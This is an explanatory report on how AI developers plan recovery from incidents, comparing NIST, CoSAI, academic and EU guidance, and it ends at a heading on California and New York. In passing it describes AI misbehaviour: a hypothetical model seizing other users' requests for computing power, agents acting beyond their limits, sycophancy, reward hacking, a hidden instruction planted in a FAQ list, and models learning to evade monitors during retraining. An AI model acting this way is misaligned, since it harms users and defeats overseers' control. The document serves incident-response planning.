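# Recovery planning in AI developers' incident response plans

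## What recovery means in an AI developer's incident response plan

An incident response plan sets out what an organisation will do before, during and after something goes wrong with its systems. Such plans come from computer security. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, dates the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) first incident response document to 1991. AI developers, the companies that train large AI models and offer access to them, have to plan for the same attacks as everyone else. They also have to plan for failures of the models themselves, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

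An incident is an event in which an AI model or system causes harm or breaks the limits its developer set. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or continuing. Recovery covers everything from containment to normal service: repair, checks, return to service, redress for people who were harmed, and learning from the incident. Few organisations are ready to do any of this for AI incidents, according to In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026).

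### What the plan contains

A plan first assigns roles. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's guide SP 800-61, assigns oversight and funding to the organisation's leaders. Incident handlers verify that an incident has happened, limit the damage and restore operations. Lawyers, press officers, engineers and the owners of the affected systems also have roles, and one person may act as incident lead. At an AI developer, the engineers would include both the people who trained the model and the people who run it, who may be on different teams.

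Severity levels determine how much of the company gets involved. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide for generative AI services that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued in September 2025 sorts incidents into ten categories. The earlier draft had four severity levels, based, according to Digital Policy Alert, on the effect on operations and data, business losses and harm to society. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which a 2025 revision replaced, has a further scale that matters more for recovery. It classes an incident as "regular" if the team can predict the recovery time with the resources it has, "supplemented" if the team needs more resources, "extended" if nobody can predict the time, and "not recoverable" if, for example, someone has published stolen data. An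 AI developer can put itself in that last position by releasing a model's weights openly, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot take the model back.

Triggers are the conditions that start each step. Nelson and colleagues want one set of criteria for declaring an incident and another for starting recovery, because recovery work can itself disrupt the service. They also point out that a thorough investigation may conflict with a quick return to normal.

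Besides defining roles, the policy should name who may disconnect or shut down a system. A model that starts misbehaving overnight stays online until someone with that authority responds. NIST suggested in 2012 that a caller who gets no answer should wait perhaps 15 minutes and then contact someone one level higher.

Communications make up the rest. Nelson and colleagues distinguish coordination among responders, formal notice to affected parties and regulators, statements to the public, and voluntary sharing of threat information with other organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It warns against assuming that a duty to report incidents creates the capacity to respond to them.

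### From prevention to recovery

A common scheme divides emergency work into prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. Prevention lowers the chance of an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with tighter security for the model's weights and more resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic had defined that level in its frontier safety framework (a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models).

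Preparedness means getting ready for incidents that happen despite efforts to prevent them. For example, SecurityWeek reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for an exercise on AI security incidents, hosted by Microsoft at its site in Reston, Virginia. The cheapest way to rehearse is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through their response to an invented incident.

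Response starts once an incident is under way. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people after people found a problem with the output. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a case of a company restricting access to limit harm.

After such a pause, recovery means finding out why the images went wrong, making a change, checking it, and deciding whether to switch the feature back on. For this work, Zhang and colleagues describe a method, the blameless postmortem, but give no example from a developer. A postmortem is a written account of what failed, why, and what will change. In a blameless one, investigators look for failures without seeking to punish anyone, hoping that the people closest to the incident will speak openly.

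### Where different schemes put recovery

Other schemes divide the work differently, and the meaning of "recovery" varies among them. The table compares the four phases with both NIST versions and the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)*.

| Scheme | Steps | Where restoring service falls | Where learning falls |
|---|---|---|---|
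| Four-phase emergency scheme | Prevention; preparedness; response; recovery | Recovery | Recovery |
| NIST SP 800-61 revision 2 (2012) | Preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; post-incident activity | Containment, eradication and recovery | Post-incident activity |
| NIST SP 800-61 revision 3 (2025) | Govern; Identify; Protect; Detect; Respond; Recover | Recover | Mainly "Improvement", a category within Identify |
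| China's Emergency Response Law (2024) | Prevention and preparedness; monitoring and early warning; response and rescue; rehabilitation and reconstruction | Rehabilitation and reconstruction | Rehabilitation and reconstruction |

For NIST, recovery means restoring systems. Staff bring them back from clean copies, confirm that they work and declare recovery complete when set criteria are met. Learning was a separate step at the end of the 2012 cycle. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were fairly rare then and recovery usually took a day or two, whereas it now often takes weeks or months. They therefore want teams to share lessons as soon as they find them, and "Improvement" now includes lessons from every other function. Recovery and learning still overlap, because the team ends recovery with a report that includes lessons. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI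 Incident Response* (2026) cites revision 3 but lists the four steps of the 2012 cycle (revision 2), which the institute considers still valid for AI.

China's law has the broadest idea of recovery, covering governments' duties after natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and public security incidents. Under the final text, which Wei (2024) compares with its drafts, the responsible government announces the end of the emergency response, guards against follow-on disasters, and arranges repairs to roads, power and water supplies. It also plans aid and compensation, settles disputes caused by the response, and reports the causes and lessons to the next level of government, while auditors check the spending. The 2007 version, translated in the National Health Commission's *Emergency Response Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2019), sets out much the same duties but doesn't require the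 formal announcement.

TC260 seems to have dropped much of this when it adapted the four phases to generative AI. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes the last phase of the draft guide as a review, with audits and simulations to improve the protocols. Zhang and colleagues likewise say the goal of recovery is to learn from successes and mistakes. A chatbot failure doesn't require rebuilding roads, but the developer still has to restore the service and may owe people money. A developer that took its headings from NIST's Recover function would plan for restoration and communication but have no heading for compensation. One that took them from the AI version of the Chinese scheme could have a good review process but no plan for restoring the service.

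### The parts of a deployed AI product

A chatbot or AI agent has several parts that the developer can change separately, so what the developer needs to restore depends on which part failed.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that it learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights that the developer can restore. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. It takes minutes to edit, and a bad edit can reach every user at once. A safety classifier is a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can fail by letting harmful material through or by blocking harmless requests.

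Tools let the model act outside the conversation, such as by searching the web, running code or sending email. Restoring a tool does not undo what the model already did with it, such as sending an email. Stored memory is what the product keeps about a user between conversations, and a false or harmful entry can remain after the model version that wrote it is replaced. The serving software loads the weights onto chips, distributes requests among them and assembles the answers. A bug in this software can corrupt the output without changing the weights.

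An invented case from the Japan AI Safety Institute shows why the distinction matters. One company builds a language model, a second adapts it for call centres, and a third deploys it with a list of frequently asked questions that the model uses. Someone hides an instruction in that list, and the model begins telling customers that all returns are free. The first two companies find nothing wrong on their side, nobody identifies the cause, and the project goes back to trial status. In a version with a better outcome, monitoring flags the edited list and the operator replaces it with a safe one while the service keeps running. The institute concludes from such cases that an operator who can stop an AI system but cannot see inside it will tend to shut down too much. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also has responders examine a generative AI application according to how its components interact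 and can change.

### Why a model failure differs from a security breach

NIST's definition of an incident, which comes from US law, centres on events that threaten the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information "without lawful authority", or that violate laws and security policies. A chatbot that flatters its users into bad decisions may not meet this definition. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST workshop presentation, therefore proposes two categories: attacks on an AI, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, and harm that an AI causes through misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction include hallucinations, sycophancy, and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the literal terms of its goal but not the purpose.

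After a breach, responders usually remove the intruder, close the security hole and restore a clean copy. A malfunction disrupts this sequence because there may be no intruder to remove, and the developer may have introduced the fault in a routine update. In that case, a backup of the current version also contains the fault.

The fault may also be statistical. A language model usually draws its answers at random from a range of likely ones, so it can handle a request well many times and badly once. Suppose a harmful answer turns up in one conversation in 10,000. A tester who runs 10,000 similar conversations on the unrepaired model has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about a thousand failures daily.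 By contrast, an engineer can often confirm that a missing security patch has been added by checking for it directly.

The service may also do harm while running normally, with good response times and no alarms, and the first sign may come from a user or a journalist. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US government agencies, runs tabletop exercises with a scenario of this kind, in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that people have been using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

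An attack can look like a malfunction. The hidden instruction in the Japanese example is an attack, but customers see a model giving wrong answers. In the first hours a developer may not know which kind of incident it has, so one plan probably has to cover both. Guidance does not yet address this overlap. Revision 3 covers cybersecurity incidents, and in May 2026 Nelson was still asking which examples would justify new guidance for AI. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon announced separate NIST work on misuse and malfunction.

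### The four tasks of recovery

Recovery for a deployed model consists of four tasks. The developer first removes the failed version. Withdrawal means ending access to a deployed model for some or all users (the EU's AI Act uses the word more narrowly), and a suspension is a withdrawal meant to be temporary. A rollback replaces the failed version of a model or its settings with an earlier version. A fallback model is a different, usually older model that can take over requests when the main model is unavailable or blocked. These steps also contain the incident, so containment and recovery overlap at this point.

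Someone must then decide whether people may use the withdrawn model again. The return-to-service decision is the documented approval to do so, together with the checks that support it. Testing cannot bring the estimated failure rate to zero, so whoever signs the decision accepts some residual risk, the risk that remains after repair. The developer can limit exposure to that risk through a staged release, giving the new version to a small share of users first and widening access if nothing goes wrong.

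A working model is of limited use if people no longer rely on it. Trust repair covers actions meant to restore trust after a failure, such as an apology, an explanation, compensation or a visible change to the product. It can begin well before the model is back in service.

The last task is to cover the costs of all this, which include staff time, computing power, refunds, lost sales and sometimes damages. In 2012 NIST advised response teams to estimate the monetary damage from each incident, partly because prosecutors might need the figure. Such an estimate does not determine whether the cost falls on the developer, its insurer, the businesses that built products on the model, or the people harmed.

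## What published guidance and research frameworks prescribe

Early research on severe risks from AI models dealt mostly with testing before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) found very little public work on what a developer should do when a dangerous model is already in use, and addressed that question in *Deployment corrections*. US agencies, an industry coalition, a Chinese standards committee and an academic have since published further advice. None of this guidance is law, and most of it is based on reasoning and other industries' experience rather than on tests on AI incidents.

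### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers that control access to a model by offering it through an interface. Their guidance therefore doesn't cover open-weight models. They had in mind catastrophes, such as several million deaths, but most of their tools also suit smaller failures.

They expected some dangers to surface only after release, because testing misses them or because people find ways to make a released model more capable. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer raises the hourly limit on user prompts. Autonomous agents that used to stall after a few minutes now keep running, and journalists discover that political opponents are using some of them to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit, with exemptions for customers such as emergency services, and lifts it again several months later, after identifying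 the attackers and adding other restrictions.

The hourly limit is one example of a deployment correction, the authors' term for a restriction on a released model. They distinguish five types.

| Type of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups; keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
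| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter the output; stop users from training their own variants; restrict what the model may do without a human |
| Limits on use | Prohibit high-stakes applications; offer narrower versions; cut off tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market; cut the power; destroy the model and its data; bar its return until an independent review approves it |

A developer can combine these, and most of them leave part of the service running. Staff then have less to restore, but they need to know which part failed, as in the Japan AI Safety Institute's call-centre case.

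A developer can't always roll back to an older version of a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that it may have to withdraw earlier versions too, if it is unclear whether they have the same fault. In another of their cases, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get itself more computing power, and the developer refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked them all for the same tendency. A developer whose only plan was a rollback would then have nothing to offer its customers. For safety-critical customers, O'Brien and colleagues also suggest falling back to conventional software or human operators.

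O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into four stages, adapted from NIST's 2012 guide. In preparation, the developer studies possible threats, sets triggers, assigns roles and agrees on fallbacks with customers. In monitoring and analysis, it watches the deployed model and sorts real incidents from false alarms. In execution, staff contain the incident, fix its cause and move customers to the fallback. Recovery and follow-up comes last, so most of the repair happens before the stage called recovery. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a fix may take a lot of experimentation and may cause new faults.

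The paper devotes about four of its roughly forty pages to recovery and follow-up, including an invented case. The developer decides whether and how to restore full service, alerts regulators and other developers where appropriate, notifies customers and offers them a remedy, and reviews what happened. The review should also explain why the developer's earlier risk assessment missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest inviting auditors or even competitors to check the review.

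The paper recommends a set process for authorising a model's return, with extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders. For a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, it recommends setting an "extremely high bar" and considering retirement if no fix is good enough. It does not specify what results would clear the bar. A footnote on vaccine trials comes closer to a usable procedure. When a participant falls ill, the investigator tells the company, which tells the regulator and an independent safety board. The trial stops if the company or the board finds the event worrying. The board investigates and recommends restarting, staying stopped, or starting slowly with more tests, and regulators review its recommendation. If an AI developer copied this procedure, the people assessing whether to restart the model would not lose revenue while it was offline.

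O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases are more precise about stopping a model than about restoring access to it. In one case, a model takes over other users' requests. An automatic rule suspends access for most customers once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that a hack is under way. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down completely, as the written plan authorizes. O'Brien and colleagues don't say who approves restoring access in any of the cases.

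O'Brien and colleagues' paper is clearest about contracts. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. The paper raises the concern that companies would hesitate more once a withdrawal could break their customers' applications. It therefore advises developers to reserve the right to make deployment corrections in their contracts or terms of use, and to require safety-critical customers to have a fallback. Guarantees of minimum uptime or quick repair should not apply in exceptional cases. Otherwise a developer could owe penalties for as long as a dangerous model stayed offline, and would feel pressure to restore it early. These exceptions would also shift some of the cost of an incident to customers.

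The support for this guidance comes from practices in cybersecurity and other industries and from the hypothetical cases. O'Brien and colleagues expected staff at leading AI companies to know much of the guidance already.

### Practice 7 of the US agencies' "Key Practices"

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary "Key Practices" for incidents in "super intelligence training and evaluation" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). They include more specific advice about restarting a system, but only the seventh practice concerns recovery.

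NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their voluntary incident practices for organisations that train and test AI agents, not for companies running a public service. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as having in mind "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. This definition excludes an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction, because the agencies count its actions as instructed. The developer of a deployed agent would need to do much the same recovery work in both cases.

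Recovery starts with rebuilding the system from verified baselines. According to a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review, these include the model's weights, the harness code (the software that runs the agent), container images (packaged copies of its software environment) and the settings of its tools. The same step applies to deployed products, but more components may need restoring, since the system prompt, a safety classifier or users' stored memory may also be at fault. Staff have to copy the failed system before they overwrite it, because the agencies also ask organisations to preserve any weights, checkpoints, logs and rejected tool calls the investigation needs.

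Engineers can confirm that a checkpoint is exactly the file they saved, but it may still contain a fault from an earlier update. Verifying a product therefore has to include checking the model's behaviour as well as the integrity of the files.

The agencies also want organisations to patch or report any vulnerabilities that the agent exploited. This works for a deployed agent that escaped through a software bug, but it fits other malfunctions poorly. If a chatbot has become too flattering, for example, it has not exploited anything, and its developer would have to find the change in training or instructions that caused the behaviour.

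A deployed agent may also hold keys to its customers' email or cloud accounts, which complicates recovery. The agencies ask organisations to revoke only the credentials they control. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that customers have to revoke the rest themselves. A developer could therefore restore a clean version of the agent while its old permissions still work in customers' accounts.

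Before a restart, operators should test the safeguards: monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms, permission limits, and the list of outside addresses that the agent may contact. Most of this applies unchanged to a commercial product, but the address list is harder to transfer because a commercial agent that browses the web has to reach sites that nobody listed in advance. Its developer would probably have to restrict the agent's actions on a site instead, such as paying or posting.

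The organisation then checks whether its strengthened controls would have caught the incident. The agencies suggest replaying the agent's recorded actions through the new monitors to see whether they raise an alarm. The recording stays the same, whereas running the model again may not reproduce the failure. A successful replay shows that the monitors would catch this sequence of actions, but engineers would need to vary the sequence to test whether the monitors would catch similar ones. Replay also cannot show whether the repaired model will behave better.

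Recordings from a public service contain users' conversations. Participants at a NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Records may also expire before anyone needs them. The TechRadar piece puts typical log retention at 90 days and reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that a Gemini model had broken into three companies. A developer that wants to use replays as evidence has to set its retention periods before an incident.

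Finally, the organisation records its decision to resume and the residual risk it accepts, and prepares an after-action report. A separate preparation practice requires senior leadership to be satisfied with the level of risk before training, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes. Together these come close to a return-to-service decision, and they can be applied to products with almost no change. Leadership's satisfaction is a loose standard, but having to record the accepted risk gives executives a reason to read the test results.

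Practice 7 also covers what the agencies call "training-safe recovery". When an incident happens during training, the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If engineers train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have learned to evade the monitor. The same could happen when a developer repairs a deployed model with further training, so the warning also belongs in a product's recovery plan.

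The agencies drew on revision 3 of NIST's incident response guide and on a NIST centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Members of a NIST consortium also gave feedback. The testing experience is relevant to keeping agents inside a test environment, but is weaker support for advice about a service with millions of users.

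The TechRadar author objects that the practices neglect outside victims. By the author's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party that was not training or testing an agent. The agencies do ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that were not its final target. But they wrote for the organisations running the agents, and a victim would need other guidance to restore its own systems. The author's company sells security services, so it has an interest in this argument.

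### Roles and thresholds in the CoSAI framework

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in October 2025, is closer to daily practice for companies that already run a service. CoSAI brings together experts from industry, government and academia. The framework covers containment, eradication, recovery and forensics together in about three of its more than 60 pages, but CoSAI also wants each playbook, a set of instructions for one kind of incident, to include steps for restoring the system.

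CoSAI provides an example table of roles, whereas O'Brien and colleagues left each developer to assign them. When a model has to go offline, an engineer does the work and the incident commander is accountable for it. The commander consults the lawyers and informs the communications staff. For external statements, the communications staff do the work and the lawyers are accountable. Holding lawyers accountable for these statements may make a company more careful about admitting fault, which matters for repairing trust.

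The table covers five activities but omits putting a model back online. CoSAI leaves that to company policy, which should establish who may put new model weights into production. Developers would benefit from adding a row for this step, because the engineer who repaired the model should probably not be the only person to approve its return.

To show that a model is ready to return, CoSAI calls for recreating or retraining it from trusted baselines. Before the full launch, CoSAI also calls for testing the model for robustness (whether it copes with unusual or hostile input) and bias, and checking the checkpoint against performance and fairness thresholds. If a developer sets these thresholds before an incident, nobody can quietly lower them to get the product back sooner. A general test suite can still miss a rare failure, so it would complement a replay of the incident but not replace it.

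CoSAI released the framework together with guidance on signing models (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). Signatures can help staff confirm that nobody has altered a checkpoint. CoSAI also suggests using material from an incident in later training. The agencies' warning about training-safe recovery is relevant here, since careless training on such material could teach a model to hide the behaviour.

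The framework's case studies cover attacks, such as the data breach at the bank Capital One and the planting of false entries in a model's memory. They are less relevant to a model that fails without an attacker, even though CoSAI's list of incident types includes harmful outputs and bias.

In China, TC260 finalized its guidelines on security emergencies in generative AI services slightly earlier, in September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024) describes a draft meant to help providers prepare for and respond to incidents. The committee took comments on the draft for two weeks in December 2024. MLex reported that the final guidelines sort incidents into ten categories. If the categories separate incidents by cause, they could help a company choose a repair.

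### When the model does not return

Some models are withdrawn permanently. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations treat withdrawal as the end of the matter, although a failed system leaves effects behind. Staff may keep using its categories, its errors remain in the records, and people it harmed may still be waiting for a remedy.

Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol and lists the evidence an auditor should find for each step. It begins with a written trigger and a signed authorisation for withdrawing the AI system. The organisation then freezes its records of what the system produced and which decisions followed, and compares the system's intended use with its actual use. Next, it reviews incidents and near misses and audits contaminated data. It also checks for procedures that still assume the system exists, skills that staff have lost, and damage to trust or to particular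 groups. The last steps cover redress, a named officer for the remaining risk, corrective action, public communication and an archive of lessons.

The evidence for the redress step comes mainly from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019 and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. Frimpong's second case, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because of bias against women, provides much weaker support. Nobody outside Amazon has verified how the tool affected later hiring, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect is an inference.

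The protocol is written for organisations that make decisions with AI, such as banks and public agencies, so an AI developer would have to adapt it. Some steps transfer easily. For example, a developer can check whether a failed model's answers have ended up in the data for its next model, much as a tax office can check its files. The concern about lost skills applies to the developer's customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest human operators as a fallback, but Frimpong cites research that automation erodes the skills people need to take over, so a customer that has relied on a model for two years may no longer have anyone who can do the work.

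Frimpong also notes that companies may not adopt the protocol, because they would have to produce the evidence most likely to count against them in court, while competitors that skip the protocol avoid that burden. Frimpong therefore expects it to work only if regulators or large buyers demand it and the law gives some protection to those who report honestly, as it does in aviation. No organisation in the paper has tried the protocol, and Frimpong leaves validating a scoring system built on it to future research. The same incentive problem probably affects the written record of residual risk in practice 7.

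### Who decides, who is told and who pays

| Source | Who decides | Evidence for a return | What users and others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | People whom the developer names in advance; the division of authority is up to the developer | Extensive testing, ideally with outsiders | The problem and their options for replacement, safety-critical customers first |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Senior leadership, which must be satisfied with the risk | Working safeguards, and controls that would have caught the incident | Notice to owners of compromised systems; details for the public where appropriate |
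| Coalition for Secure AI | The incident commander for taking a model offline; company policy for new weights | Robustness and bias tests; performance and fairness thresholds | Disclosure to affected users, with message templates approved in advance |
| Frimpong | Whoever signs the withdrawal; a named officer for the remaining risk | Not applicable, since the system stays withdrawn | Public notice where applicable, and a way to appeal past decisions |

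The sources agree most on testing a system before returning it to service, but they differ on what the tests should measure. The agencies focus on the controls around a model, which suits incidents where an agent escapes its limits, while CoSAI's thresholds cover the model's own performance, which suits a chatbot that gives biased or harmful answers. A developer of consumer products would need both kinds of check and would still have to set its own acceptable failure rate.

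Individual users get less attention than business customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer contact safety-critical customers first, such as makers of mental health applications, and say an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. This order suits a service interruption better than an incident where the people at risk are individual users who have been taking a faulty chatbot's advice and need to know which answers to distrust.

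O'Brien and colleagues suggest that service agreements set different compensation for different customers, so an individual subscriber might get credit for lost time and a business might get money for its losses. They found it unclear what developers should do for applications built on a model and for the people who use those applications. Someone without a contract, such as the target of a scam that a model helped to write, isn't covered by these service agreements. Frimpong's redress step would cover more people, since it lets anyone affected challenge a past decision and seek correction or compensation. None of the agencies' ten practices is about compensation.

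Published guidance is least detailed on who pays for recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tell developers to clarify the cost of refunds before deployment, so that money does not stop them from withdrawing a model, but they do not discuss in that passage where the money should come from. Frimpong wants a named officer to be responsible for remediation but does not specify a budget, without which the officer could do little more than keep a list of complaints.

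Repair and payment are harder to settle when control is divided between companies. In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621 on its workshop of 14 May, which more than 400 people attended. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records and the means of repair. A business that built its product on someone else's model may therefore be unable to find out what failed or to fix it. Participants wanted contracts to include notice of incidents, audit rights and commitments to provide evidence.

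These terms protect the buyer, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted terms that let the developer withdraw a model without penalty. One contract can contain both, but the two companies would still have to negotiate who bears the loss while the model is offline.

Participants also reported that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services, and that investigators struggle to reproduce incidents. In response, NIST plans to update its incident response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction, the split Raunak and Cihon proposed at the workshop. According to MeriTalk, NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

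## What the law requires about withdrawal, correction and notice

The law covers less of the recovery process than published guidance does. The European Union has rules on repairing AI systems and taking them away from users, but it has postponed the main repair duty. California mostly requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents quickly, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

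### Withdrawal and recall in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than incident responders do. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as getting a system back from the organisations that already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer therefore withdraws a model by closing it to new business customers and recalls it by cutting off existing ones.

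These definitions do not fit a consumer chatbot well. Recall applies to systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions also refer to AI systems, although other parts of the Act mention withdrawing and recalling models.

The main duty to repair is in *Article 20* of the EU AI Act. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring and other sensitive purposes, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities what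 was wrong and what it has done about it.

Article 20 requires correction when a system breaches the Act's requirements, so a compliant system that hurts someone would not necessarily trigger that duty. The article requires the repaired system to conform to the Act but sets no procedure for deciding whether it may return to use.

Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems in themselves. The European Commission's *Article 93* is more relevant to their developers because it covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures.

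The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer with a good recovery plan could base its commitments on that plan. Article 93 does not specify what evidence would end a restriction.

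### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed Article 20 by more than a year but left the Commission's power over general-purpose models in place.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers, including incident reports for the most advanced models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
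| Commission requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Correction, withdrawal and recall of high-risk systems for listed sensitive uses (Article 20) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

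The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Oddly, this means a developer recovering from an incident could bring an older system under the full rules by redesigning it, but not by making a small patch.

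The ban on sexual images can cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent and correct it. A developer therefore already needs a working repair process for this type of harm to keep its product on the market legally. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a provider should take reasonable corrective measures when users get around the safeguards.

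The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office can order a company to preserve documents. If a company fails to make a correction the office has ordered, the office can charge it a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could be charged up to €5 million a day. The office can also reclaim its supervision costs from companies that break the rules.

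### Deadlines and corrective measures in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models) to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting covers only high-risk systems, for which a separate article of the Act sets deadlines. For general-purpose models, the deadlines are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by other means.

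The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, bases the deadline for the first report on the type of harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
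| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report covers the harm, the known chain of events and the company's response, while the root cause analysis can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

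An incident counts as "resolved" only once the company has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A developer that restored its service but did nothing for the people harmed might therefore have to keep filing updates. The reporting rules set no deadline for resolving the incident.

The safety chapter is more specific about corrective measures. If a company can no longer justify a model's systemic risks as acceptable, it has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat its risk assessment before proceeding. It must also give the AI Office a written justification that includes a safety margin and explains who influenced the decision. These rules come closer than any others discussed here to requiring a decision about returning a model to service. But they depend on systemic risk, so a company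 could have to report a death without having to withdraw the model.

A repair that materially changes a model needs a full risk assessment before release. This protects users from a rushed fix but could delay an urgent one. Companies may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still hold, so rolling back to an assessed version is probably quicker than new training.

Signatories to the code also commit to providing enough staff, money and computing power to manage systemic risks, resources that the guidance in the previous section mostly left out. The code is less strict about roles. A company can satisfy it by making its head of research or product responsible for responding to serious incidents, provided that an executive without such business duties monitors the work. The person managing the recovery may therefore also be responsible for the revenue the company loses while the model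 is offline.

### Reports and frameworks in California and New York

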